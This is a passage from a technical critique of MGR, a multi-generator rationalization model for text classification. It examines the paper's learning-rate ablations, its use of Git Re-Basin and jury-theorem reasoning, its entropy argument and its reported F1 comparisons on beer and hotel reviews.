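| Palate | 66.6 | 66.9 | 57.2 |

Separate rates raised F1 by 2.2 points on appearance, 1.6 on aroma and 9.4 on palate. Liu and colleagues consider palate the hardest aspect and its gain the important one. They used the same random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) throughout their main experiments, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. When they repeated MGR with five seeds on correlated BeerAdvocate, the standard deviation of F1 on appearance was 1.5 at about 20% sparsity. If the spread is similar here, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.1, almost as large as the 2.2-point gain. The largest standard deviation on palate in the repeated runs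 was 2.3, so the 9.4-point gain is much harder to attribute to chance.

The palate result shows that the learning rates matter, but not necessarily that they work by keeping the generators different, because changing them also changes how fast the generators learn relative to the predictor. Plots of the mask differences with one shared rate would help distinguish these explanations, but Liu and colleagues do not report them.

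In the other test, using one generator instead of the average made almost no difference. If the average is the mean of three F1 scores, the two discarded generators averaged 84.3 on appearance and about 67 on palate. The first generator would then score less than a point below them.

Generators with equal F1 scores may still select different words. Suppose two generators each select as many tokens as people marked in a review, and two thirds of each selection are correct, as in the palate results. They must share at least a third of their selected tokens but could differ on the rest, so their mask difference could be as high as 0.67. Comparing the masks directly therefore gives better evidence that the explanation would stay much the same if Liu and colleagues kept a different generator.

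### Does *Git Re-Basin* explain the agreement?

Liu and colleagues argue that a different learning rate changes how fast a generator learns but not the loss it is trained to reduce, so generators with different rates can reach the same result. They cite *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), which studies how networks that start from different random values are related.

Swapping two units in a hidden layer of a neural network, together with their connections, reorders the network's parameters but doesn't change its output. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units each has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings. Two trained networks may therefore have very different parameters partly because they place similar units in different positions.

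Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the units of one network to match those of another, then mixed the two sets of parameters in varying proportions. They measured how far the loss of the mixtures rises above the average loss of the two original networks:

barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)Θ_A + λΘ_B) − ½(L(Θ_A) + L(Θ_B))

Here Θ_A and Θ_B are the parameters of the two networks, and λ runs from 0 to 1. Without reordering, the mixtures usually perform much worse than either network. Reordering made the barrier much lower and eliminated it for two ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. Ainsworth and colleagues take such results as evidence that the loss often has nearly a single basin, or connected region of low loss, if the order of the units is ignored.

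The networks can still give different outputs. Reordering a network's units doesn't change its output for any input, so any disagreement with another network remains. Because the loss is an average over many inputs, two networks with the same loss can make mistakes on different inputs. For example, two classifiers that are each right about 90% of pictures can disagree on up to 20% of them. *Git Re-Basin* supports the claim that separately trained networks can be equally good and have compatible parameters, but Liu and colleagues need the stronger claim that separately initialised generators select the same words.

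Ainsworth and colleagues had difficulty connecting networks early in training, and a barrier remained between networks trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset. They also constructed solutions that no reordering could connect, and conclude that the effect depends on how the networks were trained, not only on their architecture. To merge more than two networks, they repeatedly align one network with the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may itself have a high loss, and merges the networks in pairs instead.

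The networks in *Git Re-Basin* also have a fixed loss function, whereas a generator's loss function changes whenever the predictor learns. In the earlier example of interlocking, the loss had two low points, one where both networks use the smell sentence and one where both use the taste sentence. A generator's learning rate can affect which low point training reaches, even though it does not change the generator's loss for a given predictor.

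The shared predictor is a simpler explanation for the agreement. In the interlocking example, a predictor that fits either the smell sentence or the taste sentence pushes every generator to select that same sentence. A shared predictor can thus make the generators agree wherever they started, but they may agree on the wrong sentence.

Even if this explanation is right, the generators may not learn identical masks. If "fresh citrus" and "lovely fresh" give the same loss and the same penalty, two generators can keep selecting different phrases because switching would not reduce the loss or the penalty. Training may also stop before a slower generator converges to the same mask as the others. The agreement that Liu and colleagues observed is therefore an empirical result for one dataset, and it could be weaker on texts with several equally informative phrases.

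### What random starting values change

Research on ordinary ensembles shows how much the starting values can matter. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained image classifiers several times from different random values. Their measure of disagreement was the share of test pictures to which two networks give different labels:

disagreement = (1/N) Σ [f(xₖ; θ₁) ≠ f(xₖ; θ₂)]

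The bracket is 1 if the predicted labels differ for picture k and 0 if they agree, and N is the number of pictures. Networks trained from different starting values reached similar accuracy, but their predictions differed considerably more than those of versions of one network saved at different points during training. The parameter vectors of the networks with different starting values were almost at right angles. Differences in the order of the units could explain some of the distance between the parameters, but not the different predictions.

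Fort and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10, using three architectures whose accuracies ranged from 64 to 90%, and on larger tasks. They also compared networks trained from separate starts with variants of one trained network, made by methods such as adding noise to its parameters or randomly disabling some of its units. At a given accuracy, the networks trained from separate starts made more varied predictions, and their advantage was greater on harder problems and with more powerful networks. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) also reports that ensemble members trained from separate starts reliably end in different basins.

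These findings support using random starting values as a source of diversity, but they count against the idea that the same data and training goal are enough to make networks agree. They do not contradict the agreement among the generators within MGR, because the networks in these ensembles trained independently and did not share a predictor. They are more relevant to comparing complete runs of MGR, each with new starting values for the generators and the predictor.

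Rationale models can be sensitive to the seed too. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) compared RNP with FRESH, a method that uses a separate explanation technique to select words and then trains a predictor on them. Across five datasets, two rationale lengths and five seeds, FRESH's predictive performance varied less than RNP's. On one dataset, RNP's results still varied noticeably even when its training included human-marked words. These figures cover only predictive performance, and a model's rationales can change while its predictions stay stable.

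Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, measured both for MGR. They reimplemented it with three generators and ran it with five seeds on two datasets. One consists of artificial strings of 20 characters, in which the sequence "aba", "baa" or "abc" determines the class. The other, HateXplain, contains social media posts in which several people marked the words that justify a label of hateful or offensive. The table sets their results beside the repeated runs of Liu and colleagues on correlated BeerAdvocate, at about 20% sparsity. Each figure is a mean with its standard deviation:

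| Dataset | Prediction score | F1 of the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 86.7 ± 1.1 | 82.1 ± 1.5 |
| Beer aroma | 88.6 ± 0.8 | 72.7 ± 0.6 |
| Beer palate | 88.4 ± 1.1 | 56.6 ± 1.8 |
| Artificial strings | 99.9 ± 0.04 | 50.3 ± 11.2 |
| HateXplain | 71.1 ± 1.2 | 29.4 ± 4.8 |

The prediction score is accuracy for the beer reviews and average F1 over the classes for the other datasets. On the artificial strings, MGR classified almost everything correctly in every run, but the quality of its rationales varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.2, the largest of the five methods compared. The method from *FR Folded Rationalization with a Unified Encoder*, whose single generator shares part of its network with the predictor, had a standard deviation of 4.0. MGR's rationale quality also varied the most of any method on HateXplain.

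Ruggeri and Signorelli nevertheless state that all of MGR's generators eventually select the same mask, which is why they too keep only the first generator. If they are right, the generators agreed within each run, but the quality of the words they selected varied widely between runs. Their agreement would then not be evidence that they had found the right words.

Several differences between the two sets of experiments could explain the contrast. Liu and colleagues trained larger networks on more data. Ruggeri and Signorelli used GRUs of size 8 and 16, with about 6,400 training strings and 10,000 training posts. They also list a single learning rate of 0.001 for every method they trained by gradient descent, so their version of MGR may lack the separate rates that helped on palate. Their results show that using three generators does not by itself make the rationales stable, but they are weaker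 evidence against MGR with its recommended settings.

In another experiment, Ruggeri and Signorelli gave the methods a bad start by first training a generator to use the first token of a text as a signal for its label. MGR's later F1 on the artificial strings averaged 37.5 after 10 epochs of this training and 18.5 after 20, though its prediction score was still 89.1 after 20 epochs. Ruggeri and Signorelli do not specify whether all three generators started this way. If all three did, the experiment removed much of the diversity MGR relies on, and the failure is less surprising than it would be if two had started normally.

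### Other ways to make generators differ

MGR relies on random starting values and separate learning rates to keep its generators different, but doesn't directly require them to select different words. Some related methods explicitly train generators to differ. *Multi-Generator Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) applies this idea to networks that produce artificial data such as images. Usually, one generator produces samples and a second network tries to tell them from real ones, but the generator may end up producing only a few kinds of sample. The multi-generator version adds a classifier that identifies which generator produced each sample, as *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) explains, and training makes the generators' outputs more distinct.

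In theory, if the real data fall into clearly separate groups and each group has its own generator, each generator can learn to reproduce a different group. This helps produce varied images because the finished system picks a generator at random for each image. If the same penalty were applied unchanged to beer reviews, it could lead one generator to select the smell sentence, another the taste sentence and a third the appearance sentence. If the task is to judge the smell, only the first would be worth keeping. A similar penalty in MGR, which Liu and colleagues do not test, would therefore need to fade during training so that the generators could eventually agree.

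The penalty could apply to the generators' parameters or to their outputs. *How Good is a Single Basin?* mentions earlier ensembles that used both kinds to keep their members different. For MGR, a penalty on the outputs seems more suitable, because two generators with the same units in a different order can have very different parameters but select exactly the same words. The mask difference that Liu and colleagues already measure could be a starting point.

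Training the generators on different data might also make them more diverse. In MGR, all the generators receive the same texts at each step. They could instead receive different random samples of the dataset, as in the bootstrap, a standard method for building ensembles. But Fort and colleagues note that earlier studies of neural network ensembles found random starting values sufficient in practice, and that the bootstrap could reduce performance, for example in small ensembles. Changing only the order of the training examples may have a limited effect. *How Good is a Single Basin?* cites earlier work which found that, after a point early in training, copies of a network stay in connected regions of low loss even if they receive the remaining examples in different orders. None of these results concern rationale models, where even small differences in the selected words might help the predictor.

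Ruggeri and Signorelli's own method, GenSPP, does not use a shared predictor. It maintains a population of 50 generators and trains a new predictor for each one while the generator stays fixed. It then combines the parameters of the more successful generators, adds random noise, and repeats the process for 100 rounds. Recombination and noise keep producing new generators, and no predictor has already adapted to a different generator. The rationales' F1 was 76.0 on the artificial strings and 42.6 on HateXplain, with standard deviations of only 0.6 and 0.7. However, GenSPP also uses a different training objective and lets rationale length vary more freely, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from a more varied set of generators.

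## Why should several generators reduce bias, and does the argument hold?

Liu and colleagues support MGR with two theorems. Theorem 1 concerns spurious correlation and treats the generators as voters whose majority decides what the predictor learns. Theorem 2 concerns degeneration and relies on the variety of the selected words.

### The generators as voters

Theorem 1 reduces each text to two parts: X₁, the real reason for the label, and X₂, comments on other aspects that only correlate with the label. In the beer example, X₁ is the smell sentence and X₂ is the taste sentence. Of the n generators, k select the smell sentence and the other n − k select the taste sentence. A number α describes which sentence the predictor fits. At α = 1 it fits only the smell sentence, at α = 0 only the taste sentence, and other values lie between these extremes.

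As in the game used to explain interlocking, the payoff is the negative of the loss. It is a when the predictor fits the sentence that a generator selected and b when it fits the other one, with a > b. The predictor's total payoff is

R(α) = k[αa + (1 − α)b] + (n − k)[(1 − α)a + αb]

Raising α adds a − b for every generator that selects the smell sentence and subtracts the same amount for every generator that selects the taste sentence. The derivative is therefore

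dR/dα = (a − b)(k − (n − k)) = (a − b)(2k − n)

Because a − b is positive, whether the payoff rises or falls with α depends only on which sentence has more generators. With a = −0.2, b = −0.9 and two of three generators on the smell sentence, the payoff rises from −2.0 at α = 0 to −1.3 at α = 1. Training then moves the predictor towards the smell sentence, and a predictor that fits this sentence rewards the remaining generator for selecting it too.

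Liu and colleagues assume that each generator's random starting values lead it to the real reason with probability Pc, independently of the others. The number k then follows a binomial distribution. For odd n, the risk that the predictor learns the spurious words is

risk = P(k < n/2) = Σ C(n, k) Pcᵏ (1 − Pc)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs from k = 0 to (n − 1)/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n generators. With one generator, the risk is 1 − Pc. Theorem 1 states that if Pc exceeds 0.5, enough generators will bring the risk below any chosen level. The proof rests on the law of large numbers: as n grows, the share k/n settles near Pc, so it becomes ever less likely to fall below one half.

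### Condorcet's jury theorem

This is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, with generators in place of jurors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem for voters who choose between two options and are each right with the same probability above one half, independently of the rest. The probability of a correct majority then rises with every increase in the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

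The step from one generator to three shows why. The two extra votes change the result only if both go against the original one. With Pc at 0.67, they correct a wrong vote with probability 0.33 × 0.67² = 0.148 and overturn a right one with probability 0.67 × 0.33² = 0.073. The risk falls by the difference, from 0.33 to 0.255. If Pc is below 0.5, the extra votes overturn a right vote more often than they correct a wrong one, and the risk rises.

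Liu and colleagues estimate Pc at 0.67 for beer aroma. They do not work out the resulting risks, which the following table gives together with two less favourable cases:

| Generators | Pc = 0.67, independent votes | Pc = 0.40, independent votes | Pc = 0.67, partly copied votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.330 | 0.600 | 0.330 |
| 3 | 0.255 | 0.648 | 0.292 |
| 5 | 0.205 | 0.683 | 0.283 |
| 9 | 0.140 | 0.733 | 0.287 |
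| Very many | 0 | 1 | 0.330 |

Even in the favourable case, the recommended three generators remove less than a quarter of the risk. Reducing the risk to below 5% would take 23 generators. Under MGR's rule for learning rates, the last generator would train at 23 times the base rate, and Liu and colleagues warn that high rates can make training unstable when there are many generators.

They also state that any number of generators above one has a lower risk than RNP. For two generators, this depends on how one counts ties. Both generators select the spurious words with probability 0.11. Only one does with probability 0.44, and the derivative is zero in that case. If half of these ties end in favor of the spurious words, the risk is 0.33, the same as with one generator.

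### Votes that are partly copied

Voters can fail to be independent even if they never influence one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that shared evidence and other common causes usually make votes positively correlated. MGR's generators have the same architecture, use the same pretrained word vectors and take the same texts as input. During training, they also receive their feedback from the same predictor.

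A standard model of such dependence adds an opinion leader. Each voter copies the leader's choice with probability π and otherwise decides independently. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the leader is as reliable as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². The last column of the table uses this model with π = 0.5, so the correlation is 0.25.

If the leader favours the real reason, each generator selects it with probability 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.835, and a majority of three is wrong with probability 0.073. If the leader favours the spurious words, each generator selects the real reason with probability 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.335, and the majority is wrong with probability 0.739. Weighting these cases by 0.67 and 0.33 gives an overall risk of 0.29. Adding generators soon stops helping, because the majority vote of a large group reproduces the leader's choice.

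This can happen even when the dependence is weak. According to Karge, a large group still reaches the right answer if π is below Δp/(1 + Δp), where Δp is the probability of a right vote minus the probability of a wrong one. Here Δp is 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.34, so the limit is about 0.25, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.06.

All the generators in MGR train with the same predictor, which also starts from random values. If those values happen to favour sentences about taste, the predictor pushes every generator towards selecting them.

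The generators' starting values, however, are separate random draws, so for a fixed dataset and architecture, their selections before the first update are independent. But Pc must then exceed 0.5 for that dataset and architecture, which is a stronger requirement than exceeding it on average. The encyclopedia describes a general tension in which holding the common causes fixed makes independence more plausible, but in some circumstances most voters will then be wrong.

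Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as a jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1. By analogy, if the wording of the reviews led most generators to select the spurious words in 20% of datasets, no number of generators could bring the average risk below 20%.

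Dependence can also help. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that negatively correlated votes can make a majority more accurate because the voters make different mistakes. If exactly two of three generators always selected the real reason, the generators would be right only two thirds of the time on average, but the majority would always be right.

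The correlation between pairs of votes does not by itself determine the risk, a point that Braha and de Aguiar credit to Kaniovski. Suppose all three generators select the real reason half of the time, and exactly one of them selects it the other half. Each is still right two thirds of the time, and the correlation is 0.25, as in the copying example. But the risk is 0.50, higher than with a single generator. So the pairwise mask differences that Liu and colleagues plotted could not establish the risk, even if they separated the real reason from other words.

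### Does the real reason start with a majority?

The estimate of 0.67 comes from the 30,564 negative training reviews for beer aroma. Of these, 15,169 belong to the decorrelated subset and 15,395 do not. Liu and colleagues assume that decorrelated reviews contain only the real reason, while the others contain both the real reason and the spurious words. The real reason then occurs in all 30,564 reviews and the spurious words in 15,395:

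Pc ≈ 30,564 / (30,564 + 15,395) = 0.67

This method counts the real reason in every review, so it cannot give a value below 0.5 and cannot test whether Pc exceeds 0.5. The assumption about decorrelated reviews is also doubtful. Lei and colleagues chose these reviews by their scores rather than their wording, and a review whose smell and taste scores differ can still discuss the taste at length. If every review contained both kinds of words, the same formula would give exactly 0.5, and extra generators would not help.

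A more basic problem is that the estimate counts how often words occur, whereas Theorem 1 uses the probability that a generator selects them. An untrained generator picks tokens roughly at random, so the amount of text on each aspect should matter more than the number of reviews that mention it. Judging by the shares that people marked in the test reviews, aroma makes up about a third of the text on the three beer aspects. This rough calculation, which Liu and colleagues do not make, would put Pc at about 0.34. Three generators would then raise the risk from 0.66 to 0.73, provided that all the wrong words biased the predictor in the same direction.

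Using several generators may not reduce bias. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, describes a generator that may start by selecting the real reason, spurious words or plain noise. Theorem 1 in the original multi-generator paper leaves out noise. If noise doesn't push the predictor either way, more generators must start on the real reason than on spurious words, but they needn't be more than half of all the generators.

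Suppose, with invented figures, that a generator starts on the real reason with probability 0.30, on spurious words with probability 0.15 and on noise with probability 0.55. The probability that more generators start on the real reason than on spurious words is 0.30 with one generator and 0.49 with three. The probability of the reverse rises from 0.15 to 0.20, and the remaining cases are ties. Several generators therefore still help, although Pc is well below one half. But many cases remain tied, and the 2024 paper argues that when the data contain many spurious features, training can move a generator from noise to either those features or the real reason.

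A generator may also select different kinds of sentence from different reviews, as RNP's early selections in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* show. Its vote is then the share of reviews from which it selects the smell sentence, and k in the derivative becomes the sum of these shares. With shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, k is 1.3, which is less than half the number of generators. The predictor therefore moves towards the taste sentence, even though two of the three generators usually select the smell sentence.

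### Does the predictor follow the majority?

Theorem 1 also assumes that both sentences have the same payoffs. The game from which Liu and colleagues adapted their model does not. There, switching from the taste sentence to the smell sentence gains the predictor 9 for each generator that selects smell and costs it 18 for each one that selects taste. The derivative becomes

dR/dα = 9k − 18(n − k)

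which is positive only if more than two thirds of the generators select the smell sentence. With three generators, two are not enough, since the derivative is then exactly zero. With nine, at least seven must select it. At Pc = 0.67, this has a probability of 0.39, compared with 0.86 for a simple majority. These payoffs are only an illustration, but the required share will generally differ from one half whenever one kind of word is easier to learn.

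The lemma behind the theorem also assumes that k stays fixed while the predictor moves, although the generators are learning too. By the same payoffs, a generator does better with the smell sentence only if α exceeds 0.5. Suppose two of three generators select the smell sentence but the predictor starts at α = 0.3. The predictor moves towards smell while the generators move towards taste, and the outcome depends on which changes faster. In MGR with three generators, the generators' learning rates are three, six and nine times the predictor's, so it is hard to justify treating the generators as fixed. However, an untrained predictor should fit neither sentence well, so its early influence would be weak.

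A more convincing explanation may be that MGR needs only one generator, rather than a majority, to start on the real reason. The theorem treats fitting the smell and taste sentences as competing uses of the predictor, but a large enough predictor can learn to classify both. It needs enough examples of each, even if smell sentences are the minority. A single generator that regularly selects smell sentences can supply those examples, and the others can then lower their loss by switching. If each of three generators independently starts on the real reason with probability Pc = 0.67, at least one does so with probability 1 − 0.33³, or 0.96.

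This account is an inference, and Liu and colleagues do not prove it. It holds only if the real reason predicts the label better than the spurious words do. When both predict it equally well, as in the example with three review sentences from *Invariant Rationalization*, the loss does not push the generators toward the real reason.

### Checking the predicted risk

Liu and colleagues do not test the 25% risk for three generators, but published results allow a rough check. If the starting majority determined the outcome, about one run in four should end up selecting spurious words and have a much lower F1. Across five runs with different seeds, the standard deviation of F1 on correlated BeerAdvocate was at most 2.3 points for every aspect and sparsity level, so no single run can have been more than about six points from the average of the other four.

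At a failure risk of 0.255, five runs would all succeed with probability 0.23, so the results for one aspect are weak evidence. For all three aspects, the probability is 0.23³, about 1%, if the runs are independent and the same Pc applies to each. The results therefore fit poorly with the theorem's figure. Either Pc is much higher than 0.67 or the starting majority does not decide what the predictor learns. The alternative account fits better, because with a failure risk of 0.036, five runs would all succeed with probability 0.83.

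Ruggeri and Signorelli found a much larger spread on artificial strings, which is consistent with an occasional failure. But the spread cannot confirm the risk that the theorem describes, because nobody has estimated Pc for those data.

Results with more generators give little support to the predicted trend. On beer appearance at about 20% sparsity, Liu and colleagues report F1 scores of 79.8, 85.3, 85.8 and 85.6 for three, five, seven and nine generators. The theorem predicts that the risk falls from 0.205 with five generators to 0.140 with nine, but F1 hardly changed over that range. Each figure comes from a single run, so variation between runs could hide a small trend.

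### Variety and degeneration

Theorem 2 measures the variety of the rationales by their entropy. If Zᵢ is the rationale from generator i, then

H(Zᵢ) ≤ H(Z₁, …, Zₙ) ≤ H(Z₁) + … + H(Zₙ)

The middle term is the joint entropy, the uncertainty about all n rationales together. For two generators, H(Z₁, Z₂) = H(Z₁) + H(Z₂|Z₁). H(Z₂|Z₁) cannot be negative, so adding a rationale never lowers the joint entropy. The joint entropy also equals H(Z₁) + H(Z₂) minus the mutual information between the two rationales. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the joint entropy is never more than the sum of the individual entropies. Repeating both steps extends the result to any number of generators. The joint entropy equals the upper limit when the rationales are independent.

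Liu and colleagues conclude that MGR's rationales are at least as varied as RNP's and that this reduces degeneration. The inequality is correct, but the conclusion about degeneration does not follow, because entropy does not depend on whether the chosen words are useful. For the beer review, a generator that picks one of the four smell tokens at random has an entropy of 1.39. One that picks any of the 20 tokens at random, punctuation included, contributes more entropy, 3.00, even though it does not favor the smell tokens.

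Rationales can become more varied even when degeneration is complete. Suppose there are equally many positive and negative reviews, and each of three generators selects either a full stop or "a" from a positive review and either a comma or "is" from a negative one. Each generator chooses between the two options independently and at random. One generator's rationale has an entropy of 1.39 nats, and the joint entropy of all three is 2.77 nats. The predictor can still classify every review correctly, although none of the selected tokens expresses sentiment.

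The lower limit is also easier to reach than Liu and colleagues state, because the joint entropy equals that of a single generator whenever each rationale determines the others. They write that this happens only if all the rationales are the same. Suppose one generator marks positive reviews with a full stop and negative ones with a comma, while another marks them with "a" and "is" respectively. The two never select the same token, but their joint entropy is 0.69, the same as for either one alone.

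The predictor also classifies the rationales one at a time, so the variety it encounters is that of the pooled rationales. The pool can have lower entropy than the rationales of one generator alone. Suppose one generator selects eight phrases equally often and another always selects a full stop. Their joint entropy is 2.08 nats, the same as for the first generator alone. In the pool, half of the rationales are full stops and each phrase makes up a sixteenth, so the entropy is 1.73 nats.

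The group's failed attempt to train a predictor on constantly changing random selections also shows that variety alone is not enough.

### How accidental preferences could cancel

A better argument for MGR's effect on degeneration starts from the bias that a generator adds, which Liu and colleagues describe for a single generator. Extending the argument to several generators is an inference and is not part of either theorem.

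The earlier example of 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, each with a full stop and a comma, extends to three generators. Each selects one of the two marks from every review, with a slight preference that arises by chance. The table shows how many full stops each generator takes from positive and negative reviews:

| Generator | Preferences differ (positive / negative) | Preferences agree (positive / negative) |
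|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| 2 | 40 / 60 | 65 / 35 |
| 3 | 55 / 45 | 55 / 45 |
| All three | 155 / 145 | 180 / 120 |
| Share from positive reviews | 51.7% | 60.0% |

With generator 1 alone, the predictor can use the imbalance to lower its average loss from 0.693, the value for guessing, to 0.673. When the generators' preferences differ, the pooled full stops are almost evenly divided and the possible reduction shrinks from 0.020 to about 0.0006, so training gives the predictor almost no push to learn the code. When the preferences agree, the reduction is as large as with generator 1 alone, and the extra generators do not help.

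For small preferences, the gain grows with the square of the pooled imbalance. If the preferences are independent and zero on average, pooling n generators therefore reduces the expected gain to about 1/n of its value for one generator. Phrases such as "lovely fresh citrus smell" stay linked to the label whichever generator selects them, so pooling does not weaken that link in the same way.

The cancellation may not last. Given a full stop, the predictor still slightly favours a positive label, at 51.7%. This rewards all three generators for selecting more full stops from positive reviews, including generator 2, which started with the opposite preference. Over time, this shared reward can bring their preferences into agreement. Pooling would then only delay the code, and its benefit would depend on whether the predictor learns the real reasons first.

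Cancellation also requires the generators to select the same useless tokens. If generator 1 tends to select full stops from positive reviews, generator 2 "with" and generator 3 "a", their biases involve different tokens and can't cancel, so the predictor can learn to treat all three tokens as signs of the label. This conflicts with the reasoning behind Theorem 2, because more varied useless selections overlap less and so can cancel less.

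The attacks from *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* could test whether pooling cancels accidental preferences. Liu and colleagues found that these attacks succeeded very often against RNP's predictor, but did not try them on MGR's. If pooling does cancel these preferences, the attacks should succeed less often against a predictor trained with three generators than against one trained with a single generator, and the advantage should shrink when all the generators start from the same values.

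## Do several generators make explanations more plausible?

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested MGR on both versions of BeerAdvocate and on HotelReview, training a separate model for each aspect. They used GRU networks, GloVe word vectors and three generators. Their main measure was token F1 against the human markings.

### Correlated beer reviews

On correlated BeerAdvocate, Liu and colleagues compared MGR with three models that have one generator:

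- RNP, the original design.
- INVRAT, the model from *Invariant Rationalization*, which avoids links whose strength varies between parts of the training data.
- Inter-RAT, which Yue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Rationalization*, designed to correct for hidden common causes of the words and the label. It uses the set of possible labels as a stand-in for those causes.

The table gives F1 scores at three levels of sparsity. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation of MGR over five random seeds:

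| Sparsity | Aspect | RNP | INVRAT | Inter-RAT | MGR, main run | MGR, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | Appearance | 23.6 | 36.2 | 54.6 | 65.0 | 63.8 ± 1.0 |
| | Aroma | 37.6 | 40.1 | 51.1 | 62.8 | 61.9 ± 1.1 |
| | Palate | 24.0 | 39.5 | 40.2 | 61.1 | 57.9 ± 2.3 |
| About 20% | Appearance | 42.0 | 62.8 | 68.6 | 79.8 | 82.1 ± 1.5 |
| | Aroma | 43.5 | 37.5 | 52.8 | 71.9 | 72.7 ± 0.6 |
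| | Palate | 27.8 | 33.5 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 56.6 ± 1.8 |
| About 30% | Appearance | 30.5 | 53.4 | 60.8 | 71.1 | 70.8 ± 0.3 |
| | Aroma | 36.4 | 33.8 | 49.6 | 60.1 | 61.0 ± 1.1 |
| | Palate | 22.6 | 32.3 | 32.8 | 38.7 | 37.3 ± 1.4 |

MGR scored highest in all nine comparisons. Liu and colleagues report in their abstract that it improves F1 "by up to 20.9%". This is a difference in F1 points on one aspect, palate, where MGR scored 57.3 and Inter-RAT 36.4 at 20% sparsity, a relative improvement of 57%. The difference at 10% sparsity was also 20.9 points. In the other seven comparisons, MGR led Inter-RAT by between 5.9 and 19.1 points.

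The choice of seed does not explain these gains. The five-seed mean falls furthest below the main result for palate at 10% sparsity, where it is 3.2 points lower and reduces the lead over Inter-RAT from 20.9 to 17.7 points. For appearance at 20%, the mean is 2.3 points above the main result. Averaged over all nine settings, the main result is only 0.4 points higher than the mean.

MGR's smallest lead is on palate at 30% sparsity. People marked only 12.4% of the text for this aspect, so even a perfect selection of that length would have an F1 of only about 58. But MGR's recall on palate also fell, from 73.1% to 66.5%, when its share of selected text rose from 19% to 30%, although a longer selection could have kept all the marked words it had already found. The five-seed means show the same drop. On the other two aspects, recall rose as expected. Yue and colleagues warn that when the target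 length exceeds the length of the real reason, a generator may fill the remaining space with spurious words, but on palate MGR seems to have dropped some of the right words as well.

### How comparable are the other models' scores?

Liu and colleagues copied all the RNP, INVRAT and Inter-RAT scores in this table from Yue and colleagues, who used GRUs of size 100, half the size of those in MGR. Yue and colleagues also trained on the original mix of labels, whereas Liu and colleagues sampled equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

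The balance of labels could matter a great deal. The training data for appearance contain 202,385 positive reviews and 12,897 negative ones. A predictor that ignores the text and always outputs the overall share of positive reviews has an average loss of 0.23, compared with 0.69 on balanced data. Selecting the right words can therefore reduce the loss by much less than on balanced data, so the generator gets a weaker training signal for selecting them.

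The two groups may also have measured their results differently. If precision and recall come from the pooled tokens of all reviews, recall divided by precision equals the number of selected tokens divided by the number of marked ones. For MGR on palate at 20% sparsity, this ratio is 73.1/47.1 = 1.55, which implies that it selected 19.2% of the text, almost exactly the 19.3% that Liu and colleagues list. For Inter-RAT, the ratio is 59.1/26.3 = 2.25, which implies 27.9%, not the listed 20.8%. The comparison is therefore less exact than it looks, because either Inter-RAT selected more text than the table indicates or Yue and colleagues calculated precision and recall for each review and then averaged them.

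INVRAT's results also depend heavily on the setup. Chang and colleagues reported an F1 of 48.0 on palate when INVRAT selected 20 consecutive tokens, 14.5 points above the copied 33.5. They used different training reviews and selected a fixed number of tokens, so neither score is wrong, but the gap is almost as large as MGR's largest lead.

The most useful comparison would be between MGR and the same model with one generator, trained on the same balanced data. Liu and colleagues do not report this comparison for correlated BeerAdvocate, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the extra generators.

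### Decorrelated beer reviews

*FR* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, provides a closer comparison for decorrelated BeerAdvocate. It includes a new run of RNP with the same word vectors and network size as MGR, and it introduces FR, the one-generator model with a partly shared network. *MGR* reports the same scores as *FR* for the reimplemented A2R and DMR models, but leaves out FR and the new run of RNP.

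A2R, from *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, has a second predictor that reads the full text with more weight on some words than on others. DMR trains its predictor to treat the rationale much like the full text. The table combines the F1 scores from *MGR* and *FR*:

| Model | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP selecting one sentence (copied) | 72.8 | 65.9 | 51.0 |
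| RNP selecting tokens (new run in *FR*) | 72.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| DMR (reimplemented) | 70.7 | 59.3 | 52.0 |
| A2R selecting one sentence (copied) | 72.9 | 70.0 | 58.0 |
| A2R selecting tokens (reimplemented) | 72.5 | 63.2 | 57.4 |
| FR | 82.8 | 73.4 | 67.0 |
| MGR | 83.7 | 76.5 | 66.6 |

MGR outperforms the new run of RNP by 11.4 points on appearance, 18.4 on aroma and 1.1 on palate. These gains are the best available estimate of the effect of using three generators instead of one, although they also include the effect of MGR's separate learning rates. Compared with the copied RNP score, the gain on palate would be 15.6 points. MGR scored only 57.2 on palate, below the new run of RNP, when all its networks used the same learning rate.

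FR has only one generator but nearly matches MGR. It scores 0.9 points lower on appearance, 3.1 lower on aroma and 0.4 higher on palate. A model can therefore reach scores at this level without several generators.

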